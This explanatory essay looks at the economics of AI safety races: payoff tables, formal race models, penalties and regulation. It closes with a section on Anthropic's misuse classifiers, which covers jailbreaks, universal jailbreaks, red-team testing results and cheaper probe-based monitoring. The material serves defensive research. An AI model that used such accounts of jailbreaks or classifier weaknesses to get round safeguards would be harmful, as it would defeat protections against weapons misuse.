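# Lowering the payoff from defecting on AI safety standards: cheaper precautions, established standards and legal prohibition

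## What a developer gains by skipping precautions

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems can take precautions before releasing one, such as testing how it behaves, looking for ways people might misuse it, adding safeguards, or delaying the release until they know more. A safety standard specifies such precautions. Some companies write their own standards, and industry bodies and legislatures write others.

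A company that takes precautions spends its own money and time on them, while much of the benefit goes to its customers and the public. If its rivals are careful, a company may therefore gain an advantage by being less careful. Game theorists call this defecting, and its opposite cooperating. In AI safety, a company defects when it develops or releases a system without the precautions that a safety standard requires, and cooperates when it takes those precautions while still competing on price, quality, staff and everything else. How many companies follow a standard depends partly on how much they would gain by defecting, which can change.

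OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety*, a short post by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark from July 2019, suggests how to reduce what a developer gains by skipping precautions. It accompanied a longer paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019). Both start from the worry that each company might prefer a world in which everyone is careful, and still cut corners for fear that a competitor will reach the market sooner. In one of the post's invented examples, a company has an image-recognition model that performs very well, but its engineers have not yet evaluated it properly in the real world. A competitor is close behind in the same niche, so the company releases the model and hopes that its limited in-house testing was enough.

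Many industries reward speed without racing to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues take pharmaceuticals as their example. The most plausible explanation they give is that regulation, liability law and customers already make drug makers pay for much of the harm their unsafe drugs do. They think these pressures are weaker on AI companies, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, regulators know less about it than developers do, and much of the harm may fall on people who did not buy it.

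This worry was still current seven years after the post. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". A general slowdown goes well beyond the cooperation described in the 2019 post, in which companies would keep racing on research while maintaining some level of care. But both face the same obstacle, which is that a company that is cautious alone loses ground to its competitors.

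### Five factors that favour cooperation

OpenAI lists five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. High trust means a company expects its rivals to match its precautions. Shared upside is a large benefit to everyone when everyone is careful. Low exposure means a careful company loses little if a rival turns out to be careless. Low advantage means a careless company gains little over careful rivals. Shared downside is a large loss to everyone when nobody is careful. OpenAI uses this last factor to explain why the American nuclear industry, after the Three Mile Island accident, created and funded a private body to evaluate the safety of its own plants.

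The authors predict that companies will comply more if they expect to gain less from not complying. Their example is the USB connector, the plug that joins chargers and keyboards to computers. A manufacturer has little to gain from designing its own plug, because it would not fit most devices. On their account, the advantage of not complying is low wherever a standard already exists and deviating from it costs more than it brings in. For AI, they suggest making precautions cheaper and easier, so that companies are less tempted to ignore them. They add that governments can prohibit violations of high-stakes safety standards.

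The post offers no evidence that any of this works on AI companies, and its USB example may not carry over fully to safety standards. USB is a compatibility standard, which products must follow to work with one another. An AI system still works well on the day of its release if its developer skipped the safety tests, so somebody would have to create a penalty for deviating from a safety standard.

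### The payoff table

Askell and colleagues set out the problem in a table with two companies, each of which either cooperates or defects. This gives four possible outcomes, and a letter stands for what one of the companies expects to get in each.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | a | b |
| Company defects | c | d |

Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is then the better choice when

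p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

The left side is a company's expected payoff from cooperating, given what its rival is likely to do, and the right side is its expected payoff from defecting. The two companies have a collective action problem when neither expects to do better by cooperating, yet both would be better off if both cooperated (a is greater than d).

Each of the five factors changes one term. More trust raises p, more shared upside raises a, and less exposure raises b. Less advantage lowers c, and a worse shared downside lowers d. (A footnote in the paper reverses the directions for b and c, but the inequality and the paper's main list show that this is a mistake.) All five terms stand for what the company believes, so a company that overestimates what it would gain by rushing will rush even if the actual gain is small.

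Moving everything to one side makes the inequality easier to use:

p·(c − a) + (1 − p)·(d − b) < 0.

Here c − a is what the company gains by defecting on a careful rival, and d − b is what it gains by defecting on a careless one. If both differences are positive, no value of p satisfies the condition, so a company would do better by defecting even if it were certain that its rival would cooperate. Trust is the factor that companies can most easily work on by talking to each other, but in such a game more trust won't make cooperating the better choice until somebody changes the payoffs.

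Advantage and exposure are easy to confuse because one company's gain is often the other's loss. Advantage is c − a, the extra a company gets by defecting while its rival is careful. A company that cooperates has an exposure of a − b, which is how much it loses if its rival turns careless. The post's example of low exposure is the EU's RoHS directive, which required electronics manufacturers to stop using lead solder in products sold in the EU. A manufacturer that had switched had little to fear from one that had not, because the rival could not sell its leaded products there.

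### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the three means differ. Suppose two companies each earn 10, and precautions cost a company 3. If only one company skips them, it reaches the market sooner and takes 4 in business from its rival. Every unsafe system on the market also costs each company 2 through accidents, lawsuits and lost public confidence.

If both companies cooperate, each keeps 10 − 3, so a = 7. A company that cooperates alone pays for its precautions, loses business to its rival and suffers from the rival's unsafe system, so b = 10 − 3 − 4 − 2 = 1. A company that defects alone skips the precautions and wins business but suffers from its own unsafe system, so c = 10 + 4 − 2 = 12. If both defect, neither wins business from the other and each suffers from both unsafe systems, so d = 10 − 2 − 2 = 6.

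Both companies prefer mutual care, which gives each 7, to mutual carelessness, which gives each 6. Both will still defect, because defecting raises a company's payoff from 7 to 12 against a careful rival and from 1 to 6 against a careless one. In either case the company gains 5. It saves 3 on precautions and gains 4 in business won or won back, but loses 2 because its own system is unsafe. It ignores the further loss of 2 that this system causes its rival. It also ignores any harm to the public, unless a court or regulator makes it pay for that harm.

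Cheaper precautions raise a and b, the company's two payoffs when it takes precautions. If the cost falls from 3 to 0.5, a becomes 9.5, b becomes 3.5, and the gain from defecting halves to 2.5. Both companies still defect, even though each would get 9.5 if both took precautions and only 6 if neither did. Even free precautions would leave a gain of 2, because the business a defector takes is worth more than the harm it does to itself. Free precautions would be enough only if skipping them didn't make a company faster, or if being ahead were worth little.

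An expected penalty is the probability that somebody detects and punishes a violation, multiplied by the size of the punishment. It lowers c and d by the same amount, so it works whatever the rival does. If a regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 50 to raise the expected penalty above 5 and make defecting no longer worthwhile. With the cheaper precautions, the fine only has to exceed 25.

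A compatibility loss, such as a maker of odd-shaped plugs would suffer, lowers c but not d, because it hurts a company that deviates only when others follow the standard. Suppose the loss is 6. Defecting on a careful rival now brings 12 − 6 = 6, which is less than the 7 from cooperating, so mutual care becomes stable, meaning that neither company gains by defecting alone. But defecting on a careless rival still brings 6, compared with 1 from cooperating, so mutual carelessness is stable too. Which outcome the companies reach depends on what each expects of the other. The condition for cooperating becomes 7p + (1 − p) > 6, which holds when p is above 5/6.

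That figure is the company's trust threshold, the lowest probability of a rival's cooperation at which cooperating is the better choice. In this example it equals the original gain from defecting divided by the compatibility loss, so a loss of 5 or less would achieve nothing, and a loss of 10 would lower the threshold to one half. Cheaper precautions also lower it. If they cost 0.5, the threshold is 2.5 divided by 6, or 5/12, and a company would cooperate even if it thought its rival slightly more likely to defect than not.

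| | a | b | c | d | Gain from defecting on a careful rival | Gain from defecting on a careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Precautions cost 0.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 12 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Precautions cost nothing | 10 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine of 50, 10% detection | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compatibility loss of 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Compatibility loss of 6, precautions cost 0.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 6 | −3.5 | 2.5 |

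The post groups all three means under "low advantage", which in the paper's table is the label for c alone. The label fits the compatibility loss exactly but the other two only loosely, and using it for all three obscures a practical difference. A compatibility loss deters companies only once a critical mass of others already follow the standard, whereas a penalty deters them however many others comply, provided that somebody can detect the violation.

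The measures can also be combined. An expected penalty of 2 is too small to deter anyone by itself, but it reduces the gain from defecting by 2 in every case. Added to the compatibility loss of 6, it lowers the trust threshold from 5/6 to 1/2. A legislature with a weak regulator might therefore still achieve something if most of the industry already has its own reasons to follow the standard.

Exposure is the same in every row of the table. A careful company loses 6 when its rival turns careless, 4 in business and 2 from the unsafe system. A fine on the rival goes to the government and does not bring the customers back, so it protects the careful company only if it deters the rival. Exclusion from the market, as under RoHS, protects the careful company even if the rival defects, because a defector that cannot sell takes no business and puts no unsafe system in front of customers. The careful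 company therefore keeps at least its 7. The defector's payoff falls from 12 to zero, or lower if it has already spent money on development.

### How large a penalty has to be

The reasoning behind expected penalties comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, which a person makes if the offence promises more than the best lawful use of the same time and resources. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and it extends fairly easily to companies. Raising either the probability of conviction or the size of the punishment makes an offence less attractive. For a risk-neutral offender, only the product of the two matters. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the simplest case, in which a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as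 a $100 fine that is certain to be imposed.

Larger fines can make up for rare detection only up to the amount a company can pay. This limits Becker's conclusion that, when offenders are neutral or averse to risk, a government could employ very few inspectors and threaten ruinous fines, since catching offenders costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. In the worked example, the fine that deters at 10% detection is 50, but each company earns only 10, so it would go bankrupt before paying in full and a larger fine would add no deterrence. If the regulator caught half of all violations, a fine just above 10 would be enough, or just above 5 with the cheaper precautions. Askell and colleagues make the related point that a company that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent it.

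An offender who likes risk responds more to a rise in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and the reverse is true of an offender who dislikes risk. Becker cites estimates for seven felonies in American states in which the probability usually had the larger effect, as one would expect if offenders on balance liked risk. We can only guess whether an AI company in a race likes risk. If it does, adding inspectors to raise the chance of conviction would deter it more than an equal percentage rise in the penalty, even though both raise the expected penalty by the same amount.

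Stigler also warns that penalties must rise with the seriousness of the violation to deter the worst offenses. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, the thief may as well take five thousand. Similarly, if a safety law punished a late report as heavily as the release of an untested system, a company that had already missed the deadline would have no further reason to run the tests.

All this depends heavily on detection, which the 2019 paper predicted would be difficult. OpenAI doubts that conventional regulation will work as well for AI as it has for airlines, because the technology moves quickly and developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. If the chance of detection is low, the two remedies are to give the regulator better information or to reduce the gain that the penalty has to outweigh.

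### What the table leaves out

A table with two companies and two options each is much simpler than a real industry, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Real precautions come in degrees. A company can run half of the tests, or rush all of them, and its rivals may not be able to tell. The line between keeping an agreement and breaking it may also be unclear, in which case nobody knows exactly when to respond. More formal models of AI races let safety vary continuously and include many competitors, and some of their results differ from those of the simple table.

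Companies can also defect without meaning to. A fine cannot deter a company that does not foresee the consequences of a small safety budget, because that company never weighs the fine against the gain. Precautions that are cheap and easy to adopt might still work for such a company, and so might an inspection before release.

The table describes a single choice, but AI companies release one system after another and observe each other's releases. Suppose each company cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. In the worked example, a defector gains 5 in the first round and then loses 1 a round, which is the difference between mutual care and mutual carelessness. Cooperating is better if the company values each round at more than 5/6 of the one before. If precautions cost 0.5, the defector gains only 2.5 and then loses 3.5 a round, so the required fraction drops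 to 5/12. Repetition can therefore sustain cooperation without a regulator if rivals notice defection, and cheaper precautions make this much easier. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think a single-round table errs towards pessimism. They make an exception for very rapid progress, which could turn a long series of releases into something closer to one decisive round.

The table also assumes that companies care only about profit. The paper does not accept this as true but uses it as a worst case, since a wish to benefit people will rarely make a company more careless. It also acknowledges that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help to make them so. The 2026 petition is some evidence that the people involved care about more than profit, because its signatories asked for limits on their own employers. Its wording is also evidence that good intentions do not remove the competitive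 pressure.

The most doubtful number in the example is the 4, the business that a defector takes from its rival by arriving early. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may not be worth much in AI. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the rules are clearer, and some business scholars argue that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. If a lone defector took 1 from its rival instead of 4, the gain from defecting would fall from 5 to 2. Precautions at 0.5 would then be enough by themselves to make cooperating better than defecting by 0.5, whatever the rival did.

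Leads in AI have become short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI models into one index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top for roughly a year after its release in March 2023 and that no later model had lasted much beyond three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and a model typically held it for about seven weeks. Saving a few weeks on testing may still benefit a developer, because even a brief lead may be enough to sign contracts that outlast it, and an index of test scores does not measure customers or revenue. Short leads also mean close rivals, and by the paper's own analysis this can increase the gain from skipping tests, since a few weeks can decide who is in front when competitors are only weeks apart.

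## What formal models of AI races predict

In the payoff table, a smaller gain from skipping precautions can only make a company more careful. Researchers have also built models in which companies choose how careful to be, how fast to go or how to spend any money they save. In several of these, lowering the payoff from defecting improves safety less than it does in the table, or not at all. Four such models, published between 2013 and 2025, cover most of these possibilities. None uses data on how AI companies behave, so their results are only as reliable as their assumptions.

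### Rivals, enmity and small leads

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 1 is therefore indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe victory.

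Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile for the follower if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is what it gets by letting the leader win. The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without provoking the follower:

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

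With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. With the same lead and complete enmity, the risk is 80%. This agrees with the payoff table, since a team that is less bothered by losing has less to gain by cutting corners.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and μ, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), or a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in a newer model that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026).

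Armstrong and colleagues also concluded, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne). If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level averages only μ/((n + 1)e). Both formulas hold as long as safety stays below 1. For two completely hostile teams with μ = 1, the risk of disaster is a half in the first case and two thirds in the second. According to the EA Forum's *AI race*, private information also raises the risk.

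The information result has not held up well in later models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk. The exception is a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The 2013 model resembles that exception because the highest score always wins.

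### When the prize dwarfs the cost of precautions

A second model explicitly includes the cost of precautions and the chance of detection. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whichever behaviour has paid best. Each race is W steps long. A SAFE developer pays a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1, while an UNSAFE developer pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1. In each round the two share market revenue b in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first also wins a large prize B.

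UNSAFE developers have a probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything. In each round, they also risk being found out and losing that round's revenue.

In a short race the prize dwarfs b and c, so only the prize matters. Two SAFE developers each earn B/2W per round. Two UNSAFE developers each earn (1 − p)·sB/2W, since they finish s times sooner but may lose it all. Everybody being safe is therefore better for the developers as a group when 1 > (1 − p)s, or

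p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safe behaviour spreads is another matter. In this kind of model, a behaviour tends to take over if its payoffs against the two types of rival add up to more than the alternative's. A SAFE developer earns B/2W against another SAFE one and almost nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE developer takes the whole prize from a SAFE rival and half of it from an UNSAFE one, so its payoffs add up to (1 − p)·3sB/2W. Safe behaviour takes over when

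p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The two thresholds create three zones. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, they are as follows.

| Risk of a setback | Developers end up | The group would earn more if all were | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Unnecessary |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Unsafe | Safe | Helps |
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers the group's earnings |

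Neither threshold depends on the cost of precautions, so even free precautions would not change how developers behave in a short race for a big prize. This is a stronger version of the result in the two-company example. The chance of detection doesn't affect the thresholds either, even if an offender loses its revenue in every later round. A penalty has an effect only if it takes away the prize or the speed that wins it.

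Retaliation fails for a similar reason. Some simulated developers start SAFE and then copy their rival's last move, but by the time they respond, the rival is ahead in a race that will soon end. Adding competitors makes the problem worse. With five developers, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a single UNSAFE developer can take the prize from the rest.

The cost of precautions matters again in a long race, where revenue along the way counts for more than a distant prize. If nobody detects violations, developers who copy their rivals' last move can hold out against UNSAFE ones when p is above c/b, and universal safety earns the group more when p is above 2c/b. With revenue (b) of 4 and a cost (c) of 1, these thresholds are 0.25 and 0.5, and halving the cost halves both. Whether cheaper precautions can work therefore depends heavily on how soon developers think the race will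 end.

Between c/b and 2c/b, developers are more careful than is good for their earnings, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking there. This advice, like the bottom row of the table, depends on their measure of social welfare, the developers' average payoff. In an extension, a setback also hurts the rival, but neither version includes harm to people outside the race. On this measure, a regulator should leave a race alone even if each developer has a 30% chance of disaster. If the public bore part of the damage, the zone in which regulation does harm would be smaller.

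Unlike people, developers in this model pick one rule and follow it to the end. In a laboratory experiment, participants chose between safe and unsafe development round by round, under three levels of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led them to develop unsafely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play the same game, explains that unsafe development has a higher payoff in every round and that only the winner faces the risk built up by its unsafe choices. A player who is behind therefore risks little by choosing unsafe development.

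Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found more restraint in a model of competing states. If the rivals are only moderately hostile or the risky technology is not very capable, a state that is behind does not use the technology unless it catches up. The contrast suggests that the payoff from defecting can differ between leaders and laggards, and that a measure aimed at the average company may miss the one most tempted to defect.

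### Slowing careless rivals or helping careful ones

If speed decides a short race, incentives should act on speed. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds developers who can change each other's speed. A punisher slows down a rival that has been UNSAFE, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up a SAFE rival by sharing staff or knowledge. Both give up some of their own speed to do so.

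Punishment works even when it severely sets back the punisher. If a punisher can stop an UNSAFE rival completely but has to stop as well, neither reaches the prize. The rival then gains nothing from having been faster, so safe behaviour spreads wherever it is better for the group, and the middle zone, in which regulation would help, disappears.

Rewards have to be efficient to achieve anything. If a rewarder gives its rival extra speed g and loses k of its own, rewarders can displace UNSAFE developers when

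p > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s).

This improves on the original threshold only if g is greater than k. With s = 1.5, g = 3 and k = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. Rewarders never become common, because a SAFE developer that accepts help and gives none always does better than a rewarder. But rewarders help SAFE developers replace UNSAFE ones.

Strong punishment makes developers careful even when the risk is low and the group would earn more by rushing. Rewards do not have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. Their definition of over-regulation again leaves out harm to the public, so the case for rewards may be weaker than it looks. The punishments in their model also slow the offender down, which an ordinary fine may not do.

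### Spending the savings on performance

So far, a developer that saves money on precautions simply keeps it. In Jensen and colleagues' model, companies can spend it on winning. Each company buys computing power at a price r and divides it between safety (X) and performance (Y):

performance = B·Y^β

safety = A·X^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the company is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The exponent θ represents the safety tax, meaning how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A company's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and its safety level gives the odds that it does not cause a disaster. It then maximises

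σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X + Y),

where q is its chance of winning, σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster, and d is what a disaster would cost it.

Cheaper computing power lowers the cost of both precautions and performance. If a company doubles its spending on both, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, safety rises by about 19% if θ is 0.5. It falls by about 29% if θ is 2, because the more capable system needs more extra safety work than the company has bought. Between identical companies, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues checked this by solving many numerical cases but did not prove it.

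Subsidising a single company can also backfire, depending on the size of the subsidy. A very large subsidy makes everybody safer, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can be careful without losing the race. This assumes that the company gains nothing from extra performance once it is sure of winning. A small subsidy can raise the total risk, even if it goes to the company that fears a disaster more, because its rival may take fewer precautions to keep up.

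Companies can offset the benefit of even a tool that makes only precautions cheaper. Robert Trager and four co-authors studied this in a 2022 model, for which the group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that a company with a better safety technique can release the same system at lower risk, or a more capable system at the old risk. Competition pushes it towards the second, which can cancel the whole benefit. The exception is a company already so close to the limit of performance that going further would cost too much, so its system becomes safer instead.

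Oddly, small safety improvements may help most with the companies that care least about safety, since they are the most likely to be at the limit already. A more cautious company has been holding back, and cheaper precautions give it a reason to stop holding back. Modeling Cooperation considers it very unlikely that overall risk would rise in practice, because that requires two restrictive assumptions. Much weaker assumptions are enough for the company's response to cancel part of the safety benefit.

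It does not even need a competitor. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a single lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy (C) after other people have done an amount of safety work (S). The lab survives with probability e^(−C/S) and, if it survives, values the outcome at C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or nothing at all if S is below k. With k = 1, more safety work has these effects:

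| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 78% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

In the third column, safety work lowers the chance of survival every time. The lab still prefers this because it values the extra capability more than the added risk. This result assumes that the value of capability grows without limit. If there is a limit, early safety work still raises the risk, but later work lowers it. In the post's example of aviation, nobody would fly if aeroplanes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by getting people to fly. Later improvements made flying safer, since there was little to gain by flying recklessly. The post leaves open which stage AI has reached.

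The last column also suggests remedying this with a rule that limits how capable a system may be or requires a minimum level of safety before release. Under such a rule, companies cannot turn all of their savings into extra risk, so cheaper precautions and legal requirements may reduce risk more together than either would alone.

Faster safety research may also fail to prevent a race in a newer model of how companies pace development. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Once the more advanced company's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both face a risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good, and the risk grows with the gap. A slower pace is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster, the risk is greater, or the companies are more patient. But at least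 when the risk grows in proportion to the gap, racing remains a possible outcome even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can, because a company that expects its rival to race may race too.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in a game of this kind, which is a further reason to doubt that ignorance makes races safer. Neither finding shows how much safety research companies would fund on their own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two equal rivals, acknowledges this gap in its own analysis, which assumes that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate whatever the rivals spend.

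### A weak rule for one company in the chain

A minimum safety requirement can backfire if it applies to the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a use such as medicine. A regulator first sets minimum safety levels for one or both. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the generalist invests, and the specialist builds on the result.

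In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that the companies invest in, and customers pay more for a safer product. If the generalist brings safety to x and the specialist raises it to y, their profits are

generalist: δry − c₀x²

specialist: (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

where r is the revenue for each unit of safety, δ is the generalist's share, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of each company's work. Suppose that r = 8, that the companies split revenue equally, and that c₀ and c₁ are both 1. Without regulation each company adds 2 units, because a third would cost more than it brings in. The product reaches a safety of 4, and each company makes 16 − 4 = 12.

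Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 3.5, which the product already exceeds. Because the specialist must reach 3.5 whatever happens, the generalist can invest nothing and still collect 4 × 3.5 = 14, more than the 12 it gets by investing. The specialist does all the work and keeps a profit of only 1.75, and the product's safety falls from 4 to 3.5. In this example, any requirement between 3 and 4 makes the product less safe. Below 3, the generalist does better by investing as before.

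Requirements on both companies avoid the problem. If the generalist must reach 2.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 5, each adds 2.5 units and earns 20 − 6.25 = 13.75. Safety improves, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each had been investing too little because half of the revenue from its work went to the other. With both requirements in place, each company knows that its partner will do its share.

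Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern when companies also invest in performance. In one of their examples, a rule that applies only to specialists makes the product less safe in two of three fields, and adding a requirement for the generalist prevents this. Regulating only the generalist helps a little in all three.

The model does not include a race between generalists. It assumes that penalties are strict enough for everyone to comply, that the generalist would invest in safety voluntarily, and that the specialist would make a profit. If customers did not pay for safety, the generalist would have no voluntary precautions to withdraw. A weak rule on specialists is therefore most likely to backfire where the developer of the underlying model already does some safety work voluntarily.

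## Misuse classifiers: a precaution that became cheap

Developers rarely publish what a precaution costs them. Misuse classifiers are an exception. These programs check the messages going into an AI model and the answers coming out, and block any that would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In January 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its classifiers needed 23.7% extra computing. A year later, it reported about 1%.

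Developers also train the models to refuse such requests. Users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around this training, and a classifier gives the developer a second chance to stop a harmful answer. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and an amateur would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

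### The first version

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. A language model generated many examples of both kinds, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's message, and the other scores the answer as the guarded model writes it and can stop it partway.

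About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's chat service and its classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. The team then built the classifiers on a smaller model, added many more harmless subjects to the constitution and reset the thresholds for blocking. Compared with using no classifiers, this improved version took 23.7% more computing to answer users, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter post with the same title as the paper, adds that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

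The 0.38 figure is for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. With rules for all four kinds of weapon, the improved method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, so full protection probably blocked more answers than the 0.38 figure suggests.

A company tempted to defect would have cut its computing bill for answering users by about 19% (23.7 divided by 123.7) by removing the first version of the classifiers. Removing a version with a 1% overhead would save it about 1%.

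### Where the saving came from

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computing their classifiers needed in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the message that prompted it, since an answer can look harmless without the question. Testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often. But the computing needed rose by 50%, because a larger model now had to read the answers as well as the messages.

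The next step was to stop using the expensive classifier on everything. A smaller classifier reads all exchanges and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the larger one, which decides whether to block them. The smaller classifier can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm leads only to a second check. The cost of such a system is

C₁ + f·C₂,

where C₁ is the cost of the first check, C₂ is what the second check would cost if it read everything, and f is the share of exchanges that reach it. The smaller classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one, so if C₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier it replaced. Much of this came from newer underlying models and better engineering, which by themselves made the larger classifier three times cheaper.

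The first check accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 total, or 77%, so C₁ was the obvious next target. As a language model writes, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. This takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each word or part of a word. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

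When the first check is a probe, C₁ is close to zero and almost all the compute goes to the second check, which runs on about 5.5% of exchanges. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. This works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

In earlier Anthropic research, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe performed about as well as a separate classifier costing 2% as much to run as the main model. They put the probe's cost at 0.1%, but only as an illustration, because the true figures would reveal confidential details of the model. Nobody had yet attacked those probes directly, so the later human testing was a necessary check.

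| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

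The paper's summary reports a 40-fold reduction in computing, which compares the last row with the second, the design that uses the most computing of the four. Compared with the original design, the reduction is about 29-fold, which lowers the overhead from 23.7% to a little under 1%.

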